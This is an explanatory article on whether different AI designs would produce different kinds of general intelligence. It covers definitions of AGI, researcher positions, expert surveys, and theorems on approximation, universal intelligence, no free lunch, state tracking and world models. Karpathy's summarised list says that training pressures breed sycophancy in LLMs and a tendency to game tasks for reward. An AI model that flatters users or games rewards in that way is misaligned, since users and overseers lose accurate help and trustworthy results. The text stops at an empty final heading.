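# Whether Different AI Designs Would Produce Different Kinds of General Intelligence

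## The question, its terms and the main positions

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that is competent at a wide range of tasks, including new ones, rather than only in a single field such as chess or translation. Nearly all of today's leading AI systems are built in the same basic way. Developers train a very large neural network (a web of simple numerical units whose connection strengths change during training) to predict human-written text, then train it further on scored tasks. Some researchers instead arrange the network differently, replace text prediction with trial and error or video prediction, or combine networks with the explicit rules of older AI.

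Researchers disagree about how much these choices matter, and the disagreement covers two claims that people often treat as one. The *reachability claim* is that more than one design could attain general intelligence, given enough compute (the arithmetic operations spent on training or running a model). The *distinctness claim* is that general intelligences of different design would differ in kind and not only in degree.

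The reachability claim and the distinctness claim can each be true without the other. One project might train a network on text while another trains a simulated creature from nothing, by reward alone. If both reach general intelligence, and the results have the same strengths and weaknesses, work the same way inside and pursue the same goals, then the reachability claim is true and the distinctness claim is false. If instead the text-trained network is the only AI design that can reach general intelligence, whatever the budget, and it is thoroughly unlike the human brain, the one general intelligence that everybody accepts, then reachability fails but distinctness holds for the only pair that anyone can compare. A benchmark on which a rival network equals today's dominant design is therefore evidence for reachability and, if anything, mild evidence against distinctness.

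The words "given enough compute" need a limit. *The Universe of Minds* (Yampolskiy, 2014) points out that a mind with infinite resources could solve any problem by brute force, so if "enough" can mean infinite, the reachability claim is true but uninformative. In practice, brute force fails outside toy problems. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, notes that it fails even in chess, where progress came from searching more cleverly. "Enough" therefore has to mean an amount that somebody could physically and economically supply.

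### Three definitions of general intelligence

One family of definitions measures breadth. Its most exact member comes from Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, both of whom are among the authors of the DeepMind report. An agent's score is a weighted sum of its performance over every computable environment:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ), summed over all environments μ

Here π is the agent, V(π, μ) is the total reward it can expect to collect in environment μ, and K(μ) is the length of the shortest program that generates that environment, so simple environments count for more. Nobody can compute the score exactly, because no procedure finds K in general, but it is still a useful reference point. The score is continuous and has no threshold, so "attaining" general intelligence is a matter of degree. Because the score is an average, two agents can earn the same one by doing well in quite different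 environments.

A second family of definitions uses human performance as the standard. Genewein and colleagues use AGI to mean roughly the median human level on most cognitive tasks. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report that language models drafted and human researchers checked, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) prefer to define it as the ability to do most economically valuable work at or above human level. The choice of definition affects forecasts. In the 2023 round of the large expert survey that the RAND report draws on, the median date for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047. The median for full automation of labour, which also requires employers to deploy the machines, was 2116. Rewording the question without changing the definition moved answers by ten to fifteen years.

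By a lenient standard, AI has already reached general intelligence. In a Comment in *Nature*, four scholars at the University of California San Diego (Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks) argued that current large language models, or LLMs, are general intelligences. Erika Johnson reported for the university that their standard requires breadth across domains and real depth within them, but not perfection, a human-like architecture or a body. The scholars note that Stephen Hawking dealt with the world almost entirely through text and synthetic speech. If they are right, one design has reached general intelligence, which settles half of the reachability claim. Whether a second design can do so remains open.

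The third family of definitions concerns learning. In its best-known form, from the AI researcher François Chollet, intelligence is the efficiency with which a system turns limited experience into new skills. The news site Transformer illustrates this with driving in *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*. A teenager in Florida needs 50 supervised hours of driving to qualify for a licence, while Waymo's driving system has covered more than 200 million miles, plus billions of simulated ones. A definition based on performance would compare how well the two drive, but one based on efficiency compares how much driving each needed, and by that measure the machine is far behind. In the same article, Adam Marblestone, a neuroscience-minded researcher who runs the non-profit Convergent Research, suggested that humans may be better only at learning what matters in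 a human world, not at learning in general. If so, a test of efficiency partly measures whether a learner's inductive bias (its built-in preference for some solutions over others that fit the same data) suits the test.

The definition of general intelligence affects both what is compared and how much the systems can differ. A learning-based definition applies to an architecture together with its training procedure, while a performance-based definition applies to the finished model. Genewein and colleagues note that their theoretical ideal is a learning algorithm, so it cannot fairly be compared with a model that has finished training. Two systems that beat people at every task can differ only in how far they exceed human performance on each one. Systems that match the median human on most tasks may each fail at some, but not necessarily the same ones.

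### What "different in kind" could mean

It is easy to make one mind differ from another. Yampolskiy proves that there are infinitely many minds by taking one with a favourite number, N, making a copy whose favourite is N+1, and repeating the step forever. Adding one more nanosecond of delay to each computing step works equally well. If such differences counted, the distinctness claim would be trivially true, even of two copies of one program. Three senses of "different in kind" are worth arguing about.

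Systems may have a different *profile of abilities*, where tasks that are easy for one are hard for the other and the pattern persists with more training. They may run a different *internal algorithm*, reaching the same answers by different steps. Or they may have different *goals and dispositions*, so that two systems with equal abilities use them for different purposes. None of these differences implies the others. For example, two chess programs can have the same goal and play at the same strength, though one searches millions of positions and the other uses something closer to intuition.

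In neuroscience, David Marr, who studied vision, held that an information-processing system needs explaining at three levels: the problem it solves, the algorithm and representations it uses to solve it, and the physical machinery that runs the algorithm. (A representation is the pattern, inside a brain or a network, that stands for some input.) Systems can match at one level and differ at another. For example, one program sorts a list of names by repeatedly swapping neighbours that are in the wrong order, while another splits the list in half, sorts each half and merges them. The two programs solve the same problem with different algorithms, and either can run on any make of chip. A system's profile of abilities belongs to Marr's first level and its internal algorithm to the second. Goals fit the scheme less well, because two systems able to solve all the same problems may still be disposed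 to take up different ones, so goals need a separate heading.

Philosophers call the loose coupling between levels multiple realizability, the thesis that different physical systems can have the same mental state. McGrath and Russin (2024), in *Multiple Realizability and the Rise of Deep Learning*, explain it through chess. People play the game with carved pieces, with coconuts in the sand or on a computer, and a piece is a pawn because of its legal moves and starting square, not its material. The thesis favours reachability because it removes one reason for tying intelligence to a single kind of machinery. It also means that a difference in how two designs are built does not by itself establish distinctness. But it shows only that two differently built learners could arrive at the same function, not that they will.

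McGrath and Russin add that a network's architecture does not determine which algorithm the network ends up running. A neural network with several layers can in principle approximate any function, including one specified as a set of symbolic rules, and researchers have reconstructed the syntax trees of linguistics from the internal states of language models that nobody had designed to contain them. Identifying the algorithm therefore requires looking inside the network. Their chess example shows how looking can help. An observer who did not know the rules could guess that the pieces in the front row all move alike, since they are identical in size and shape.

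Examining a system's internals can also mislead. *The Giant Hippocampus* (Seol, 2026) retells an experiment in which Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording applied the standard tools of neuroscience to the MOS 6502, a 1970s microprocessor of about 3,510 transistors whose workings engineers understand completely. When they disabled transistors one at a time, they found some whose loss stopped *Donkey Kong* but not the other games tested. These transistors carried out generic operations that *Donkey Kong* happened to use and the other games did not. The patterns in the data were real, but none of the methods recovered how the chip computes. A measured similarity or difference between two networks is therefore not enough to show whether their algorithms are alike.

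### The design choices

A design approach is the set of five choices that define how an AI is built. The *architecture* is the fixed computational layout of a network before training. The *training objective* is the quantity that training raises or lowers, such as error in predicting the next word. The third choice is the *training data*. The *learning paradigm* is the source of the learning signal: imitation of human data, trial and error for reward, or prediction of sensory input. *Embodiment* means having sensors and actuators through which a system acts in a physical or simulated world and learns from the results. Six families of design recur in the debate.

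Nearly every LLM uses the transformer, an architecture Google researchers introduced in 2017. A program first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each into a list of numbers. In every layer, an operation called attention then mixes information between tokens. The network scores how relevant each earlier token is to the current one, converts the scores into weights that sum to one, and adds up the tokens' contents in those proportions. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, has 96 such layers and 175 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. The last layer yields a probability for every possible next token. Because the network compares all pairs of tokens, the computation attention requires grows with the square of the text's length. Transformers can also process images. The Vision Transformer cuts a picture of 224 by 224 pixels into 196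 patches and treats each patch as a token.

A recurrent network reads a sequence one item at a time and carries forward a memory of fixed size. At each step it computes a new memory from the old memory and the new input, h(t) = f(h(t−1), x(t)), and uses the new memory to produce its output. State-space networks such as S4 and Mamba are recent relatives. Their basic update is linear, h(t) = A·h(t−1) + B·x(t), which lets hardware process a whole sequence in parallel during training. In Mamba, some of the coefficients vary with the input. The computation that both types require grows only in proportion to the length of the sequence. Genewein and colleagues mention S4 and Mamba as a way to handle arbitrarily long inputs. However, both types must compress everything they have read into the fixed memory, whereas a transformer can go back to the original tokens.

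Diffusion language models borrow a method from image generation, in which a network learns to remove noise from a picture until a clean one remains. With text, trainers blank out a random share of the words in a passage, and the network learns to restore them. To write something new, the system starts with only blanks and fills them in over several passes, many words at a time and in no fixed order. The network is often a transformer, but its training objective and order of writing differ from those of a standard language model.

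In joint-embedding prediction, a network predicts abstract summaries of data rather than the raw data itself. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, calls his version the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture, or JEPA. One part of the system summarizes the visible part of a scene, and another predicts the summary of what is hidden, such as the next moment of a video. The summaries leave out details such as the exact movement of every leaf. They can serve as a world model, an internal model that predicts how an environment will change, including in response to actions. Transformer reported that a robot running Meta's V-JEPA 2 moved unfamiliar objects on command.

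A reinforcement-learning agent observes a situation, acts, and may receive a reward. Training makes the actions that led to more reward more likely. AlphaZero, a DeepMind system from 2017, used one algorithm to beat specialised programs at several board games without seeing any example games. Some agents also learn a world model, which they use to try out actions before choosing one. Reinforcement learning is now also part of LLM training. After training a model to predict text, developers give it coding and mathematics problems whose answers a program can check, and reward correct answers.

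Neurosymbolic hybrids combine a neural network, which handles perception and language, with explicit symbols and rules, which handle structured reasoning. Systems built on rules alone dominated AI in the 1970s. Researchers interviewed doctors about bacterial infections, for example, and coded the answers as hundreds of if-then statements, but this left out whatever the doctors could not put into words. Yuan Cao, a former DeepMind scientist who now runs Unreasonable Labs, argues that an LLM can recombine what it has stored but cannot revise its own concepts, and that an evolving graph of concepts would fix this. The evidence so far is thin. The company's showpiece was a layered lattice modelled on a butterfly's wing, but when two journalists at Transformer gave the same problem to an ordinary LLM, it produced a design that looked much the same to them.

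These names refer to different kinds of design choice. "Transformer" and "recurrent" describe architectures, "diffusion" and "joint-embedding" mainly describe objectives, and "reinforcement learning" describes a learning paradigm. One system can fit three of these labels at once, so anyone who claims that different designs do or do not lead to different minds should say which choice is varying.

### Who holds what

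*The Scaling Hypothesis*, an essay by the pseudonymous writer Gwern prompted by GPT-3's release in 2020, is an early and full statement of the view that scale and data matter more than architecture. GPT-3 was 117 times the size of its predecessor but otherwise much the same, with an architecture that Gwern calls obsolete. Yet it could learn new tasks from a few examples in its prompt, an ability nobody had designed into it. Gwern generalises from this to the hypothesis that intelligence results from applying simple units and simple learning rules to diverse experience at sufficient scale.

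Gwern also proposes a mechanism that bears on distinctness. A large network contains a vast number of smaller candidate solutions. Those that memorise do well early in training, but no network can memorise every sum on the internet, and as examples accumulate, the most efficient solution that still predicts the text is one that actually does arithmetic. If hard, varied data eliminates every solution except the real algorithm, different architectures should end up with the same one. In support, the essay quotes Matthew Botvinick of DeepMind, whose group saw networks learn how to learn regardless of their specific architecture, provided that the system had a memory, that reward shaped the memory, and that the tasks were related. The explanation is plausible, but its weak point is the assumption that each problem has a single most efficient solution, when which solution is most efficient may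 depend on the architecture.

In *The “it” in AI models is the dataset*, James Betker (2023) concluded from almost a year of training generative models at OpenAI that "pretty much every model" trained on the same dataset, with enough parameters and training time, converges to the same point. Large diffusion models built from convolutions (filters that slide across an image), for example, produced the same images as generators built from transformers. Betker wrote that the dataset determines behaviour and that architecture is only a means of delivering compute to it. The post gives a practitioner's impression without measurements, and it covers only models trained to reproduce a dataset, not systems that learn from reward. Since the dataset is itself a design choice, Betker's thesis implies that some design choices would make minds different, even though architecture would not.

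Others in this camp think the work is largely done. In 2023, Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig claimed that current LLMs had already achieved the most important parts of AGI. *Position* (2026), which argues for systems of cooperating agents, quotes this claim and replies that returns to scaling a single model are diminishing. Scaling laws, the fitted formulas that predict a model's error from its compute, size or data, do show diminishing returns, but smaller reductions in error need not mean smaller gains in what a model can do.

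A second group holds that current designs lack something essential. Before leaving Meta, LeCun said that scaling LLMs alone would not lead to human-level AI, and his new company is building world models instead. Rich Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, thinks that intelligence comes from trial and error. David Silver, who studied under Sutton and led DeepMind's reinforcement-learning programme, has raised over $1 billion to pursue that idea without human data. Sutton also wrote "The Bitter Lesson", an essay on the superiority of brute computation that supporters of scaling often cite, so the disagreement is less about compute than about how to use it. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, calls 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling and says that the field is now "back to the age of research again, just with big computers".

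Researchers disagree about how much current AI methods must change to reach human-level AGI. Genewein and colleagues report a "relatively broad consensus" that the current recipe, which trains a large transformer to predict text, fine-tunes it and then gives it extra computation at the time of use, will not get there unaided. They separate evolutions of the recipe, such as better memory, learning that continues after release and training in interactive environments, from paradigm shifts, such as wholly new architectures or brain-like hardware. They expect some of the evolutions to be necessary but decline to make predictions about paradigm shifts. *AGI Requires a Coordination Layer on Top of Pattern Repositories* (2025) draws a similar line between those who would keep the LLM and extend it with long chains of reasoning and those who, like LeCun, would replace the foundation. Someone who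 wants an extra component and someone who wants a new foundation can both say that "scaling isn't enough" while disagreeing about what is missing. Neither position entails the distinctness claim, because someone can believe that only a world-model design will reach human-level AGI and have no opinion on how alien the result would be.

The transformer's dominance is weaker evidence about which designs could work than it seems. Seol, an independent researcher who thinks that using a single architecture for every task is a mistake, attributes it largely to economics: graphics chips are good at multiplying large matrices, and transformers consist mostly of such multiplications, so money and effort went into transformers. If that is even partly right, rival designs have had too little compute for their record to count heavily against them.

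The third position is that many routes exist and lead to different kinds of mind. Its classic text is "The structure of the space of possible minds", a 1984 paper by the British philosopher and computer scientist Aaron Sloman. Shanahan (2018), in *The Space of Possible Minds*, explains that the phrase covers animal minds, extraterrestrial minds, forms that could have evolved but never did, and AI "in the whole range of possible ways we might build" it. Sloman wrote that the space has many discontinuities, and is neither a continuum nor split by a single boundary between things with minds and things without (passage reproduced in Mind Matters, 2022). Yampolskiy describes the accompanying research programme, which was to survey what different minds can do and then explain the results by the different virtual machines (machines defined by software rather than hardware) that could produce them.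 In later writings Sloman added a second space of "niches", or sets of requirements, alongside the space of designs, and expected trade-offs rather than a single right architecture. The argument depends on the discontinuities, because in a smooth space any two minds would have a series of intermediates between them, and "different in kind" would shade into "different in degree".

Andrej Karpathy (2025), in *The space of minds*, brings the idea to present-day LLMs. Animal intelligence is a single point, or a little cloud, in a large space, and Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, traces its position to the pressures that formed it. For animals the post lists four:

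- an innate and continuous stream of consciousness of an embodied self, with a drive to keep the body in balance and preserve itself in a dangerous physical world;
- thorough optimization for natural selection, hence strong innate drives for power, status, dominance and reproduction, and ready-made survival heuristics such as fear, anger and disgust;
- a fundamentally social life, with a huge share of compute going to emotional intelligence, models of other minds, bonding, coalitions, and telling friends from foes;
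- a tuned balance between exploring and exploiting, which shows up as curiosity, fun, play and world models.

For LLMs the pressures are different:

- most of the training signal comes from the statistical imitation of human text, which yields a shape-shifter that can mimic any region of its data, and all later training is bolted on to that;
- developers increasingly fine-tune the models by reinforcement learning on sets of problems, which breeds a tendency to guess at the underlying task and collect its reward;
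- companies increasingly select models by large-scale comparison tests for daily active users, which breeds sycophancy, a bent towards whatever wins the average user's upvote;
- abilities are much more jagged and depend on the details of the training tasks. Animals face many tasks at once, some against active adversaries, and failure at any of them can mean death, so the pressure is towards general competence. An LLM that miscounts the letter r in "strawberry" does not die of it.

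Karpathy adds that the substrate differs (transformers against brain tissue), as do the learning algorithm and the manner of existence. An animal keeps learning in one body, while an LLM starts from fixed weights, processes its tokens and stops. Karpathy considers the objective most important, since it determines where optimization leads in the long run. These are all differences in causes, and the other side disputes that different pressures must produce different minds. Karpathy also concedes that LLMs digest human artefacts and so remain partly rooted in animal intelligence.

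Betker's and Karpathy's positions conflict less than their slogans suggest, because neither treats architecture as the main factor. Betker credits the dataset and Karpathy the objective, so both accounts imply that a transformer and a recurrent network that learned from the same text with the same objective would be very similar.

Marblestone's 2026 remarks also fit this third position. They suggest a difference in profile, since human cognition may be one path among many, with biases that suit faces and social life but are of no particular use in predicting how a protein folds. Marblestone also sees a difference in goals, because models trained on human writing seem to pick up roughly human values, while a system that learns only from its own experience would not. For a difference in internal algorithm, Genewein and colleagues cite Neil Lawrence's argument that people can take in and give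 out very little information compared with what their brains process, which forces them to form compact, deep abstractions. A machine with fast input and output is under no such pressure and may form other abstractions, or none. Genewein and colleagues reply that training on human data seems to transmit human abstractions at least to some degree, but they leave open whether that is enough.

### Surveys and stated odds

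The most often quoted figure comes from the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, the main American learned society in the field. AAAI (2025) published a survey of its community with a report on the future of AI research, and 76% of respondents thought "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to yield AGI.

The survey had 475 respondents. About 20% were students, 67% gave academia as their main affiliation and 19% corporate research, and just over half worked in North America. Respondents chose which themes to answer. About 55% answered the questions on reasoning and 31% those on embodiment, so the 76% may well be a share of fewer than 475 respondents.

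Live Science's *Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree* reported the survey result as a judgement on scaling LLMs, and Fortune (2025), carrying an AFP story, cited it in support of LeCun's remark. The question was about scaling all current approaches, of which LLMs are only one. Because it asked only about scaling, a researcher who expects LLMs to succeed once they have a better memory could still answer "unlikely". The 76% figure therefore has no bearing on the distinctness claim. Other answers in the survey show what some respondents thought was missing: of those who took the reasoning questions, 61.8% held that symbolic techniques must make up at least half of any system that reasons at human level.

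The survey result is also becoming dated. Reinforcement learning and other late-stage training have since come to match or overtake text prediction as the part of training that uses the most computing power, so "current approaches" no longer means what it meant in early 2025. Genewein and colleagues list recent AI results unlike any the respondents had seen, including a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow can blow up in finite time under an outside force, and the translation of a 500,000-line program from one programming language to another in under two weeks. AAAI does not appear to have repeated the survey in 2026. It followed the report with video panel discussions. AIhub's *AAAI 2025 presidential panel on the future of AI research* (2025) presented the first, on AGI, that December.

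Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, said in a podcast interview quoted by Transformer that existing techniques might scale up to AGI "with some innovation". He put the chance that "one or two big ideas" are still missing at roughly 50%.

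## What mathematical results say about different designs

Mathematicians can address parts of the dispute with proofs, because they can reason about whole classes of design at once. But each theorem holds only under its own assumptions, and few theorems bear on both the reachability claim and the distinctness claim.

### What networks can represent

In 1989, George Cybenko and a group including Kurt Hornik proved versions of the universal approximation theorem. They showed that for any continuous function over a bounded range of inputs, and any margin of error, however small, some network with a single layer of units between input and output will stay within that margin at every point in the range. One way to see why is to build the function from bumps. Each unit's output steps up as its input passes some threshold, the difference between two such steps is a bump, and enough narrow bumps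 of the right heights will closely follow any continuous curve. Researchers have since proved similar theorems for recurrent networks and transformers.

A Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, reads and writes symbols on an endless tape. A design is computationally universal if it can imitate every Turing machine. In the 1990s Hava Siegelmann and Eduardo Sontag proved that recurrent networks are universal in this sense if their units hold numbers of unlimited precision and the networks can run for as long as necessary.

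Together these theorems give the reachability claim some weak support, because many designs have some parameter setting that comes close to whatever function a general intelligence computes. But the theorems give no reason to think that training would find that setting, or that the network would be small enough to build. A plain lookup table is universal too, but one that lists the right response to every combination of 100 on-off inputs needs 2^100 rows, about 1.3 × 10^30, and each row has to be filled in. The theorems have no bearing on the distinctness claim, because they concern the functions a design could represent, and two designs that could represent all the same functions may still learn different ones from the same limited data.

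### A score over every environment

The Legg–Hutter measure, the sum of 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ) over environments μ, defines general intelligence without reference to an agent's design. Legg and Hutter's original paper, *Universal Intelligence* (2007), defines the agent π as a policy, a rule that gives the probability of each action after any history of observations, rewards and earlier actions. The sum covers every environment that a computer program can describe and whose rewards never add up to more than 1. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program for environment μ on one fixed universal computer, called the reference machine.

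Each extra bit of program halves an environment's weight, so an environment with a 10-bit program counts 1,024 times as much as one with a 20-bit program. In Legg and Hutter's examples, IBM's chess computer Deep Blue scores very low, because chess is a single, fairly complex environment and Deep Blue is useless in the rest. A crude agent that records which actions brought reward after each observation, and usually repeats the best one, scores higher. A longer memory raises the score again, and so does looking more than one reward ahead. AIXI scores highest. It is a theoretical agent that considers every environment consistent with its history, weights each by its simplicity, and picks the action with the greatest expected reward. Nobody could run AIXI, and *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) notes that building a practical test from the score is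 not straightforward either.

The formula has no term for an agent's inner workings, so it scores a transformer, a recurrent network and a person on the same scale. This makes reachability (which designs can score above a given level) a well-posed question, but the formula doesn't answer it. The question also depends on there being a single scale.

Leike and Hutter (2015) proved in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that an agent may never recover from a bad choice of reference machine. Legg and Hutter had thought the choice hardly mattered, because any universal machine can imitate any other using a fixed translation program, so switching machines adds at most the length of that program to K. This is a good defence for a system that only predicts, since a bad choice makes it commit only a limited number of extra mistakes, and it learns from each one. But the measure is for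 agents, and a translation program of just 30 bits can change an environment's weight by a factor of a billion.

Leike and Hutter start from any computable policy, however foolish, and choose a reference machine that puts most of the weight on one special environment. This environment behaves normally while the agent follows the policy, but gives no further reward once the agent departs from it. They call this weighting the dogmatic prior. An ideal agent that starts with it expects to lose all future reward by departing, so it will follow the policy unless it expects almost no reward from the policy either. While it follows the policy, it observes exactly what it would in a normal world, so it never learns that it could depart without losing all future reward. On a suitable machine of this kind, the foolish policy scores close to the maximum, and AIXI, built for the original machine, scores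 close to the minimum.

Leike and Hutter conclude that Legg–Hutter intelligence, a measure Hutter helped to invent, is "entirely subjective". The machines in their proofs are contrived, and a convincing account of which machines are natural might exclude them, but they saw no prospect of one. Without such an account, the measure cannot determine what counts as general or which of two designs is more general, because each may score higher under a weighting of environments that favors it. This allows for general intelligences with different strengths and weaknesses, but does not show that any exist.

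### No free lunch, and the reply from simplicity

David Wolpert's no-free-lunch theorem of 1996 shows that all learning algorithms do equally well on cases they have not seen, when their performance is averaged over all possible problems and every problem counts equally. This seems to cast doubt on the idea of a general learner.

A small example shows why. Three on-off switches have eight possible settings, and a hidden rule assigns each setting a yes or a no. A learner sees the answers for six settings and must guess the other two. There are four ways to fill in the missing answers, all consistent with the six already seen. If all four are equally likely, any guess about either setting is right half the time, no matter how sophisticated the algorithm that makes it.

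Goldblum and colleagues, in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023), accept the theorem but dispute its relevance. Nearly all the problems it averages over are noise. There are far fewer short programs than long strings, so fewer than one string in a thousand has a description more than ten bits shorter than itself. But real data, such as images, text and measurements, are full of regularities, and Goldblum and colleagues argue that neural networks have an inductive bias toward simple patterns that suits such data. They also cite earlier work on universal learners showing that a bias toward simple answers is enough for learning wherever the data are simple.

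Legg and Hutter illustrate this preference with the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8. Most people say 10 comes next, but the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 fits the same four numbers and gives 58. Only a bias towards simplicity favours 10. Some critics reject that bias as a foundation. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes the attempt to define intelligence by decisions in a wide range of environments, but objects to justifying the weights by Occam's razor (the maxim that the simplest adequate hypothesis is best). The argument of Goldblum and colleagues is less exposed to this objection because it rests on an empirical observation about the data people care about, rather than on simplicity as a principle of reason.

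If the reply is right, no free lunch is not an obstacle to reachability. A design needs a bias that fits the world, and more than one design may have one. The reply also counts somewhat against distinctness, since learners that share a preference for simplicity should often settle on the same patterns. But "simple" means short in some language, and Leike and Hutter's result suggests that the choice of language can matter a great deal. The simplest pattern, like Gwern's most efficient solutions, may depend on the architecture. Two designs could therefore generalise differently when several patterns fit the data, and only experiments can show how often that happens.

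### Five shuffled cups

The approximation theorems don't account for how many steps a network takes. Other results do, and they show differences between architectures. Suppose someone lines up five cups and repeatedly swaps two of them, and an observer has to report the final order. An observer who watches the swaps one by one only has to remember which of the 120 possible orders the cups are in and update it after each swap.

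A transformer processes all the swaps together, rather than one after another, in a single pass through a fixed number of layers for each output token. TC0 is the class of problems that circuits of fixed depth can solve for inputs of any length, if the circuits may use units that take a majority vote of their inputs. With numbers of realistic precision, a transformer can solve only problems in TC0 in a single pass. Tracking five cups is among the hardest problems in a class called NC1, where circuits may grow slowly deeper as the input gets longer. If NC1 is larger than TC0, as most complexity theorists believe, then no transformer can track five cups through an unlimited number of swaps in one pass. The same proof does not work for four cups, because shuffles of four items, unlike shuffles of five, break down into simpler stages.

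*The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (William Merrill, Jackson Petty and Ashish Sabharwal, 2024) proves that this limit also applies to state-space networks such as S4 and Mamba, even though they carry a memory forward from item to item. The cause is the linear update that makes these networks fast to train. In S4, the memory after many items is a sum with one term per item, and hardware can compute the terms in parallel. In Mamba, the coefficients vary with the input, but they rescale each entry of the memory separately, and a series of rescalings gives the same product in any order. The order of cup swaps does matter, since swapping the first two of three cups and then the last two gives a different arrangement from making the same swaps in reverse order.

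An ordinary recurrent network's nonlinear update forces it to process the items one at a time, so a single layer is enough. In the experiments, as the theory predicted, simple recurrent networks learned the task with one layer, while no fixed number of layers was enough for transformers, S4 or Mamba's state-space layer. The transformers and state-space networks also struggled on easier tracking problems, even though no theorem rules out their solving them. Following a chess game from only the starting and finishing squares of each move involves the same difficulty, as does working out what a piece of Python code will do.

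This is a difference in kind between designs, at least in their abilities. More data and more parameters per layer do not remove it. The step-by-step processing that lets a recurrent network track the cups also makes it slow to train on parallel hardware.

But the limit applies to one pass, and a language model can make many. The model can write down the order of the cups after every swap. To produce the next order, it needs only the last one it wrote and the next swap, which is a small, fixed amount of work that a few layers can do. A thousand swaps then take a thousand rounds of writing, and the text serves as the memory that the architecture lacks. Merrill and Sabharwal have proved more generally that a transformer can solve every problem that needs only a fixed amount of memory, including the cups, if the number of written steps grows in proportion to the input. *The Impossibility of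 Inverse Permutation Learning in Transformer Models* (2025) cites further research on when extra output tokens increase what transformers can express.

The cups example gives no reason to rule out transformers or state-space networks as routes to general intelligence, as long as they can write out their working. The only difference it then shows between designs is that a transformer must write out its steps to track the cups, while a recurrent network can track them without writing anything.

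A fixed number of layers can also handle a limited number of swaps, and training sometimes finds more than one way to do this. In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) trained transformers to combine series of shuffles and examined how they did it. Every network had learned one of two mechanisms. Some combined the shuffles in a tree, pairing them and then pairing the results, so that eight shuffles took three rounds instead of eight. Others first worked out whether the total number of swaps was odd or even, which is easy to compute and rules out half the possible orders, and then used the tree to choose among the rest. Networks with the same skill and the same kind of architecture can therefore use different algorithms, so a difference in algorithm between two systems does not necessarily come from a difference in design.

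### Must a general agent have a world model?

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that an agent with a certain kind of generality must have an internal representation of the world. Such an agent can't work the way the roboticist Rodney Brooks proposed in 1991, when he argued that the world is its own best model and that intelligent behaviour can arise from perception and action without any internal representation.

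Researchers use the phrase "world model" for video generators, learned simulators and several other things, as *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) points out. Richens and colleagues use it more narrowly, for an estimate of the probability that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state, for every such combination.

Their environment has a finite number of states, and every state is reachable from every other. The probabilities never change, the agent sees the current state in full, and it has at least two actions to choose from. A goal is a sequence of sub-goals, such as reaching one state and then another, or an either-or choice between sequences. Its depth, n, is the number of sub-goals in the longest sequence. The agent need not be perfect. On every goal up to depth n, its chance of success must be at least (1 − δ) times the best achievable chance,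 where δ is its failure rate. Given all this, anyone who can watch the agent's choices can work out each probability P with an error of at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For a transition with even odds and an agent with a 10% failure rate, goals of depth 101 determine the transition probability P to within 7.5 percentage points, and goals of depth 10,001 to within 0.75. P can be estimated closely even if the agent fails at most goals, provided it maintains its modest success rate on very deep ones.

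The proof works by offering the agent bets. For example, a robot might have to push a sticky door that opens on 70% of pushes. It must push ten times, and its first action commits it to betting either that the door will open at most r times or that it will open more than r times. If r is six, "more than six" has a 65% chance, so a good robot picks it. If r is seven, "more than seven" has only a 38% chance, so a good robot switches to "at most seven". An observer who sees the switch at seven can infer from the robot's choices alone that the door opens roughly seven times in ten. More pushes give a finer estimate. An imperfect robot may choose wrongly when the two options are close, which makes the switching point less precise but still detectable. Repeating the procedure for every state, action and outcome recovers the whole model.

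This result does not apply to an agent that pursues only immediate goals. Richens and colleagues proved that even perfect performance on next-step goals reveals nothing about the probabilities, since the agent only needs to know which action is best, not how good it is. The variety of goals also matters, because a policy that is optimal for a single reward contains only part of the information about its environment, according to *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (2026).

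The theorem holds whatever the agent's architecture or training, so it does not favour any route to general intelligence. Richens and colleagues read it as a reason to build explicit world models, as LeCun proposes, because learning one is unavoidable. That is a reasonable engineering judgement, but the theorem is just as useful to LeCun's opponents. If a language model or a reward-trained agent without an explicit world model ever meets the theorem's conditions, it must have learned a world model anyway. The theorem does not establish whether such systems can meet those conditions, which is the reachability question again.

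The result limits how much agents of different designs can differ in what they learn about the same environment, but not in how they store or use it. If two such agents both meet the conditions, the model recovered from each must be close to the truth, so the two models must be close to each other. One agent might store the probabilities and search through them for a plan each time it receives a goal. Another might have a ready-made response for each goal and nothing inside that resembles a simulation. An observer who sees only their choices would recover the same model from both. Richens and colleagues state that they prove a model is present in the policy, not that the agent plans with it.

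The theorem restricts the agents' own goals even less. Richens and colleagues describe it as the missing member of a set of three inferences. Planning takes a world model and a goal and works out the behaviour. Inverse reinforcement learning takes behaviour and a world model and works out the goal. Their procedure takes behaviour and a goal and works out the world model. The goal is an input that the experimenter supplies, so the result has no bearing on what an agent would pursue if left alone, and an accurate model is useful for almost any purpose. (Whether agents with different final goals would seek the same means, such as resources, is a separate argument, known as instrumental convergence.)

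The shared content can leave out causal knowledge, so two agents could be equally general by the 2025 theorem's standard and still differ in what they understand about causes. Richens and Tom Everitt had earlier proved that an agent able to adapt to changes in its environment must have learned a causal model. Adapting in this way is a stronger requirement than handling many goals in one fixed environment. When two features of a state always appear together, the transition probabilities usually cannot show which causes the other, and an agent can meet every goal without knowing. Not knowing would matter only if somebody changed one feature independently.

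### Extensions and criticisms

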